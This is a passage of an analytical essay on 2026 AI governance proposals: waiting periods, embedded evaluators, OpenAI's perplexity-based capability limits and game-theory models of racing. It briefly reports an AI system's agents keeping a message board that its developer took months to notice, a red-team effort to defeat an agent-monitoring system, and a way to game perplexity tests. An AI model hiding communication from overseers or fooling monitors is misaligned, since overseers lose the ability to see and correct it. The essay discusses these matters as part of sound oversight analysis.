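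Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees on both points.

But he doubts that the rules on assessment and testing would have much force. A company could meet a requirement to write a risk report without saying anything useful, and he does not know how a legislator could word the requirement to prevent this. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. His example suggests that legislators can't just make the best voluntary reports compulsory and expect the same candour. However, a company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a legal filing has a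 different purpose from an internal policy. Independent audits would help if the auditors could reject bad reports.

### The waiting period

The waiting period, the most novel part of the outline, targets the step in recursive self-improvement when a new model starts work on its own successor. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to in the near future. A compulsory wait would give human researchers time to examine each new model before it contributed to the next.

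Anthropic's trial applies to models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training ends, the company will not use such a model for research intended to make the next generation more capable. If Anthropic has found the model safe for internal use, staff may still use it for safety and security research during those 14 days. This could give safety work a short head start.

A 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the legal minimum Amodei wants. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Competition may also explain the gap, since a company that waited 90 days alone could lose a three-month lead.

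Suppose a developer needs 120 days to get from one finished model generation to the next, and all of this work depends on the newest model. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days, an increase of about 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days, an increase of 75 per cent.

These are upper limits, because researchers would keep working during the wait. They could prepare data, build computing clusters and continue with the older model. If the older model lets them work half as fast as the new one would, a 90-day wait yields as much work as 45 days with the new model. They then need only 75 more days, so the full cycle takes 165 days.

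| Length of wait | Cycle if all work stops | Cycle if work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 127 days (6% longer) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 150 days (25% longer) |
| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 165 days (38% longer) |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's trial would barely slow the company down, while the legal version would slow it considerably. Both waits would have a larger effect as development sped up. If AI cut the cycle from 120 days to 30, a 14-day wait could lengthen it by nearly half and a 90-day wait could quadruple it. Even if building a new generation took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. The rule is therefore better at preventing runaway acceleration than at slowing today's progress.

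It does not limit how much more capable each generation is. A developer limited to four steps a year would have reason to make each one as large as possible, and large steps are harder to study safely than small ones. The effect of the wait would also depend heavily on definitions. Developers might divide a big advance into updates too small to trigger the wait, or use a model for research shortly before they declared its training finished. Regulators would need access to training records to detect either practice.

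### What the six-week delay covers

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before developers train it further for particular kinds of work. Amodei said no safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident would be, although accidents at other companies had already given reason for caution.

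Smaller-scale research and development continues during the delay, so researchers can keep testing ideas for the next model, which may improve the eventual training run. Anthropic will therefore probably lose less than six weeks of progress. But according to The Straits Times, the company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic says it is using the time to improve safety and security. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and running its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it is revising its training data and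 reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment.

The number of security fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. The staff transfers are more informative, because they take people away from making models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic will delay again if it judges in January that its safety and security work has fallen short. The company will make that judgment itself, soon after a stock-market flotation that gave it new shareholders to satisfy.

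### Embedded evaluation in practice

Embedded evaluation was the first of Amodei's proposals to go into practice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

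METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If Anthropic does so, METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

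These terms are much better than most outside reviewers get. Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but may still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

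Evaluators had already found new vulnerabilities during two short visits, both listed in METR's *Updates*. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In the other, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did a similar exercise at OpenAI. Evaluators who stay longer can also check whether a company has fixed what they found.

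The limits of access were clearest in another METR study, published on 5 November, for which METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

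A company might prefer not to announce such a finding, and the public would have struggled to learn it any other way. Yet Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this would make the work harder for others to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic removed the information because it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

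The second reason is serious, because a safety report that helped rivals speed up would defeat its purpose. But it also gives a company grounds to withhold almost anything important about recursive self-improvement. McCandlish noted that the study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. The programme's narrower redaction rules might have kept more of the analysis public, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture". Letting a regulator read the full version in confidence would address both of McCandlish's concerns, and the evaluator would no longer be the only outsider to have seen it.

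Mowshowitz complains that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He says companies have let evaluators in but withheld some access to protect their intellectual property and because full access is expensive and inconvenient. Anthropic's promise leaves room for this complaint because it compares evaluators to employees who assess risk, and those employees may see less than the ones who design and train models. Its new restricted clusters make the problem harder, because the models that most need outside scrutiny are also the ones Anthropic has most reason to keep from outsiders and most of its own staff.

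The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case. If evaluators are to see a laboratory's secrets, their security should be as good as the laboratory's.

Others doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that people with an employee's access also get as many documents as an employee does. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He called the arrangement a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more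 enthusiastic and hoped it would become standard. Both can be right, because a small team can find serious problems in the areas it examines but can't vouch for the rest.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

In September, Pachocki (2026) recalled in *An Alien Mind* that an experiment in 2023 had convinced him he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. On 22 November he proposed that developers commit to common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman adopted this idea as OpenAI's position in the company's proposal of 30 November.

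Anthropic and OpenAI proposed two principles. The first is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and relax the limit as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up humanity's control over its future.

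The first principle goes further than most safety policies, which assume that a sufficiently well-aligned system is acceptable however capable it becomes. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. For example, an AI might run a national economy exactly as its citizens wish but make decisions that nobody can follow. The citizens could not tell if it began to make mistakes, and might be unable to take over if it did. On this view, alignment is necessary, but people must also remain able to check and overrule the system.

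In the near term, OpenAI would base the conditions for passing the first threshold on "monitorability", meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. One current monitoring method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki would accept a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone.

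Like Amodei, OpenAI bases part of its argument on competition. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Common limits would let careful developers keep improving their models without falling behind competitors who take less care. According to the Greek site Infocom, OpenAI also wants the standards to cover different technical approaches and to restrict misuse by outsiders.

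Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He admitted that it was not a natural position for him to be excited about. He said society should decide how far machines should exceed people. But a developer cannot directly measure the gap between human and machine intelligence, so OpenAI needed a more practical measure for the thresholds.

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

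OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well these probabilities fit a text that the model has not seen before. The formula, which *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives in equivalent notation, is:

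perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. P₁ is the probability the model assigned to the actual first token, P₂ is the probability it assigned to the actual second token given the first, and so on. The logarithm of perplexity, or log-perplexity, is the average "surprise" per token.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e to the power of 1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

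*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, on test data from OpenAI's internal code. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems. The company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI therefore associates small decreases in log-perplexity with large changes in what its models can do. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model, and would reach about 50 per cent in the expected range.

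Pachocki argues for using perplexity because he believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space. Tests of particular skills can find only the skills that somebody thought to test. Perplexity could show that a model had become more capable in general before anyone knew exactly what it could now do.

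He also expects AI to drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring can improve. Perplexity would still work as a measure if AI systems did most of the research and people no longer understood every change. Because it is a continuous number, developers could also see that they were approaching a limit before they crossed it.

The evidence for a close link between perplexity and danger is weaker. It comes from a small number of models at one company, OpenAI, which changed other things over the same period. Most importantly, it taught its models to reason at length. In a list of caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore shift its effort from pre-training to reasoning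 and make its model more capable without changing its perplexity.

Pachocki also concedes that laboratories use different training data and different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) noted in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text that mixes many kinds of language, and they built a test that covers 546 domains. A laboratory that specialises in code could score far better than its competitors on OpenAI's data but only about average on a collection of novels.

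The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it has predicted the word no better. Developers can solve this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because anyone who sees it in advance can train on it.

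A company near an agreed limit would benefit from making its model look worse on the test. For example, it could flatten the probabilities the model reports, which would raise the model's perplexity without changing how it ranks tokens. To be confident of the result, inspectors would need to run the model themselves on text they had kept secret. Outsiders currently cannot verify even OpenAI's published scores, because the underlying code is private.

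Pachocki also cautions that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since some of any text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, he expects apparent progress to slow while smaller improvements bring larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then become less cautious as models improved. Critics outside OpenAI share some of these doubts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, who says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

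Publishing the scores was still useful. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, at some risk to itself, and proposed a measure specific enough for others to criticise. Perplexity would work best as one of several warning signs. A large improvement would trigger closer testing, and whether the developer could continue would depend on the other tests.

### Six questions for both proposals

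The questions set out earlier for any arrangement show how close each proposal is to a rule that someone could apply. The comparison uses Amodei's outline for legislation, not Anthropic's voluntary steps.

| Question | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's shared limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parties bound | Companies at or near the frontier under American law | Developers that agree to take part |
| Activity restrained | Training, internal use, release, and the use of new models to build successors | Progress past agreed levels of capability |
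| Checks | Government bodies, approved testers and embedded evaluators | Left open |
| Consequences of a breach | Officials could stop training, use or release; companies remain liable for harm | Left open |
| Duration and changes | Until legislators change the law; the responsible agency could extend a wait | Limits relax as safety methods and human abilities improve; nobody yet has the task of deciding when |
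| Newcomers | Covered once they come near the frontier | Invited to join, with no means of compelling them |

Amodei's outline is closer to a working rule, but legislators would have to settle its most contentious details: how near the frontier a company must be, which capabilities call for which safeguards, and how large an improvement starts the waiting period. If the boundary moves with the frontier, a model once subject to the strictest rules could fall outside them as the leaders advance, without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this but would cover more companies each year as the technology spread.

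Mowshowitz's question about who audits the risk assessments, and who decides whether they are good enough, also needs an answer. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. If a government agency does the auditing, it must compete with those developers for staff.

OpenAI has left more of its scheme undecided and has set no date for agreeing on a first limit. IBTimes Australia reports that Reuters found Pachocki had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The 30 November proposal also did not settle what role governments would have. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, so he evidently expects governments to have some role.

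The hardest gap to fill is who may raise the limit. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it has not proposed a procedure for making that decision. If the developers decide among themselves, the companies that would profit from a higher limit will also judge whether it is safe.

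## When competing companies have reason to keep an agreement

Competing companies can keep an agreement that no court enforces if each expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Researchers study when this holds using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models suggest that rivals have good reason to hold back if they share the danger, would soon notice a breach and could still respond to it.

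### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by breaking the agreement (defecting), whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each company prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. The table gives example payoffs, in arbitrary units, to one of two companies.

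| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies hold back | 3 | 4 |
| The company races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The company holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in what a company gets by racing while its rival holds back. It gains 2 in the dilemma but loses 1 in the assurance game, perhaps because a poorly tested model could cause an accident that ruins its developer too.

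At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read these remarks as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race an assurance game. The remarks are weak evidence for this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits when its rivals slow down and so has reason to say the same thing.

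### Repeated dilemmas and slow detection

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may keep an agreement if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one defects, after which both race forever. This threat works better the more a company values the next period relative to the present one. Call this weight w, a number between 0 and 1. A company has a low w if it is impatient or expects the rivalry to end soon.

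Holding back earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. A company that values the next period at least half as much as this one therefore keeps the agreement.

This calculation assumes the rival notices the breach after one period. If the breach goes unnoticed for four periods, the defector earns 5 in each of them before the punishment begins. The condition is then 3 ≥ 5(1 − w⁴) + w⁴, so w must be at least about 0.84. A company with a weight of 0.7 would keep the agreement if its rival noticed a breach after one period, but break it if the rival took four.

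Faster detection can therefore keep an agreement from failing, even if what each company stands to gain or lose stays the same. This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. OpenAI took months to notice its own agents' message board, and a rival with no access to the company would probably have taken longer.

Racing forever is an extreme response to what may have been a mistake, and a milder punishment can also work. If both companies race for two periods after a defection and then return to the agreement, the defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two periods. The agreement holds if w + w² ≥ 1, which requires a weight w of at least about 0.62. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also see value in some forgiveness, because errors and misunderstandings can otherwise start a cycle of distrust.

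Either kind of punishment works only if the rival can still respond. Suppose a breach has probability q of giving the defector an irreversible lead, after which it earns 5 in every period. If the attempt fails, both companies race forever as before. The agreement now holds only if w ≥ 1/(2(1 − q)).

| Chance that a breach wins permanently | Weight needed on the next period |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
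| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | No weight is enough |

Once the chance reaches 50 per cent, patience no longer gives companies enough reason to keep the agreement, because a patient company also puts a higher value on a permanent win. Recursive self-improvement could create this situation if a few months of hidden progress let a company pull steadily further ahead. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress weakens companies' reasons to cooperate, because it makes development more like a game they play only once.

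### How much confidence a company needs

In the assurance game, a company needs to be confident enough that its rival will hold back before it has reason to do the same. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when p is 0.5 or more.

The confidence a company needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose it has five rivals and a single defector would spoil the agreement. The company must then be at least 50 per cent confident that all five will comply. If they decide independently, it needs about 87 per cent confidence in each, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. With ten rivals, it would need about 93 per cent.

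In practice, the rivals would not decide independently, because they watch one another and see much of the same evidence. If all five were certain to make the same choice, 50 per cent confidence in the group would be enough. An agreement can help to align their choices by taking effect only when everyone has signed, so that no company has to go first. The same dependence makes the agreement fragile, since one public breach could persuade everyone else to leave.

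Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate, and the other four concern the payoffs. In the two-company assurance game, each change in the table below would by itself reduce the confidence a company needs before cooperating from 50 to about 33 per cent.

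| Condition | Example of a change in payoff | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: more to gain if everyone cooperates | Mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 | Customers pay more for well-tested models |
| Low exposure: less to lose by cooperating alone | Holding back alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | The agreement proceeds in short steps, so a company loses little before it can withdraw |
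| Low advantage: less to gain by defecting alone | Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | Courts make a careless developer pay for accidents |
| Shared downside: more to lose if everyone defects | Mutual racing is worth 0.5 instead of 1 | An accident at one company damages trust in all of them |

Trust and payoffs influence each other. When a company lets its rivals see how it behaves, they have more reason to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to trust them. Trust and cooperation can also erode in the same way.

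Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple in several ways. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and may defect unintentionally by underestimating how much safety work they need. If the terms are unclear, nobody can be sure whether a company has broken them. Even a perfectly trustworthy company could not assure its rivals that it was complying with a term as loose as the White House accord's "critical areas".

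They also make other pessimistic assumptions. They assume companies care only about profit, although the people who run them also care about the effects of their products. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, while noting that companies that enter a market later often do better.

### Which game the AI companies are playing

Many people who oppose a pause argue that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which whoever breaks an agreement could win permanently. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because secretly racing ahead would be too easy and too rewarding. Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build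 without using, and which its rivals can retaliate against if it uses them. He argued that, in safety advocates' view, building a superintelligence is the same as using it, so a rival that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

The post replies that the winner also faces the danger. Let W be the value of winning, D the value of a disaster (a negative number), and p the probability that the winner's system causes one. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A company that builds it while its rivals hold back can expect (1 − p)W + pD. It would rather hold back too if this is negative, which means that

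p > W/(W − D)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the probability of disaster must be above 50 per cent for the companies to have reason to keep an agreement. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

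A probability of disaster just above 10 per cent is not enough to make an agreement likely, because a company would then hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. The post assumes that losing to a rival with a safe system is as bad as winning is good, and that each company has an even chance of winning if both race. On those assumptions, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company needs to be about 63 per cent confident that its rival will hold back when the probability of disaster is 15 per cent, and about 44 per cent confident when it is 20 per cent.

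As the post says, how bad losing would be does not change which of the two games the companies are in, but it does affect how confident a company must be in its rival's compliance. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the company in the 20 per cent case would need about 71 per cent confidence instead of 44. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling permanently behind therefore makes inspections more important even in an assurance game, but it does not rule out an agreement.

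In reply to the post, one reader suggested that the gain from winning could equal or exceed the loss from disaster. For an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that government officials take this into account but thought that the heads of AI companies might. If so, agreements between companies could be harder to keep than agreements between governments, even if both thought disaster equally likely.

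*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, at least between rival economies. In its formula, each side's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a side that slows down alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out disasters that harm both sides, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while loss of control lies in the future. This claim about how leaders think may be right about some of them, but the incidents of 2026 made the shared danger seem less distant to Amodei, who urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

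Whether a company has reason to keep an agreement may also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, with an assumed 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. When both states consider losing control bad enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they consider it less bad, they may need to trust each other to pause, or they may race anyway. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

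In the model, two competitors are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. This is a bad sign for agreements between AI companies that are only a few months apart, although companies have less at stake than states that fear domination by a rival. A smaller prize for winning leaves more room for a pause, and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can do the same. The preprint also describes signs that experts and the public are increasingly worried about losing control of AI, which would favour restraint if the people directing the race share that worry.

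### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, found that giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

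Another number, "enmity", describes how much each team minds losing to another, and is the same for all teams. It is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few example cases.

| Case | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
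| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum ability 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum ability 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum ability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In these examples, adding teams raises the risk, and so does knowledge of ability. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If no team knows where it stands, cutting safety is more of a gamble, so teams cut less. The last row is an exception, because when enmity is low and ability matters little, sharing everyone's position is safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is still safest if no team knows any position.

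This result may not count against embedded evaluators, because Armstrong and colleagues model teams that have no agreement and choose only once, so nobody can use information to detect a breach and respond. They also note that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve. Rivals need to know whether a company is keeping its promises, but not how close it is to its next breakthrough. An evaluator with full access could confirm compliance and keep the rest confidential.

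This separation would be difficult for OpenAI's proposed capability limits, because a report that a company was approaching a limit would reveal how advanced its AI was. The separation would be easier for a rule about waiting periods or safety tests.

### Models of pacing from 2025 and 2026

In newer models, companies can observe one another over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the fastest possible development. There is no risk while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, but going further exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

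The outcome depends on the size of this risk. When it is low, firms that start level cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour alone. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. The boundaries of the intermediate range are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

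In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns slightly less than if it races immediately (0.3396 versus 0.3448). An agreement can do the most good in this situation, because the companies need to change their expectations of each other more than their interests.

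Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because it lets firms advance faster while pacing and so reduces the benefit of racing. If g rose to 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Safety research might therefore help companies keep an agreement as well as make their models safer.

Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the delay is six months and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly races can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In much of the intermediate range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by tracking models before release.

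*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which transparency can do harm. A firm that stops can never restart, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will race whatever happens. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, they may stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can do harm in this middle range because each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Companies might reduce the temptation to wait by slowing down in small, matching steps, so that each gains little by going second.

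Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Making commitments credible helps in some of the environments they consider, but not all.

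Experiments test whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, players can expect 59 points if both always develop safely. If both always develop unsafely, they can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, although the unsafe choice still yields more in every round. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development fits the laggard's temptation in the model by Roussel and colleagues. It suggests that companies trailing the leaders may need more inducement to join an agreement.

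*Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* uses a similar game in which the safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and the unsafe choice by 1.5. A disaster wipes out earnings only for the company that took the risks. That assumption is reasonable for a product failure, but loss of control over superintelligence could also destroy careful competitors and people who never took part.

The theoretical models of pacing have a related weakness. The disaster in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives firms a reason for restraint because it ends their profits. A cyberattack that hurts thousands of people but leaves the developer in business would give them much less reason. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if firms also considered harm to society. Otherwise, companies have more reason to agree on preventing loss of control than on preventing harms that fall mainly on others.

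### What company agreements do well

In the models, a leading company becomes more interested in restraint when the danger from AI threatens the company itself. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* therefore seems too sweeping when it argues that those with the most power to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so. When companies face that danger, agreements have several practical advantages, although each depends on conditions that may not last.

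A company can act quickly on its own. Anthropic gave METR's staff access about a month after promising it. Agreements between companies can take longer, and the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its founding to announce even an agreement on sharing information. How quickly companies can agree depends on whether their leaders already want the same thing and whether competition law allows the agreement.

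An agreement among a handful of leading developers also requires much less confidence than one among dozens. In the assurance game, a company with two rivals needs to be about 71 per cent confident that each will keep the agreement. But a small group is enough only while everyone outside it is well behind, and a long slowdown gives outsiders time to catch up.

Agreements can reveal information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Rivals learn something about a company's intentions from whether it accepts or refuses inspection. This works best when evaluators can report a breach without the company's permission, and when key evidence is not removed to protect trade secrets, as it was from METR's study of Anthropic.

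Voluntary inspections can show which inspection methods work, before much depends on them. For example, companies could plant deliberate violations and see whether evaluators find them. Askell and colleagues describe a precedent in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties. Trials of AI inspections will be most useful if companies publish the failures and outsiders can repeat the tests.

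Agreements also allow more time for safety work, and, as Amodei argues, developers need not lose their commercial advantage if they slow down together. The value of that time depends on how quickly safety research progresses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the chance of a safe system after t years of work as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5, the chance is 39 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after two. If λ is 0.1, it is only 18 per cent after two years.

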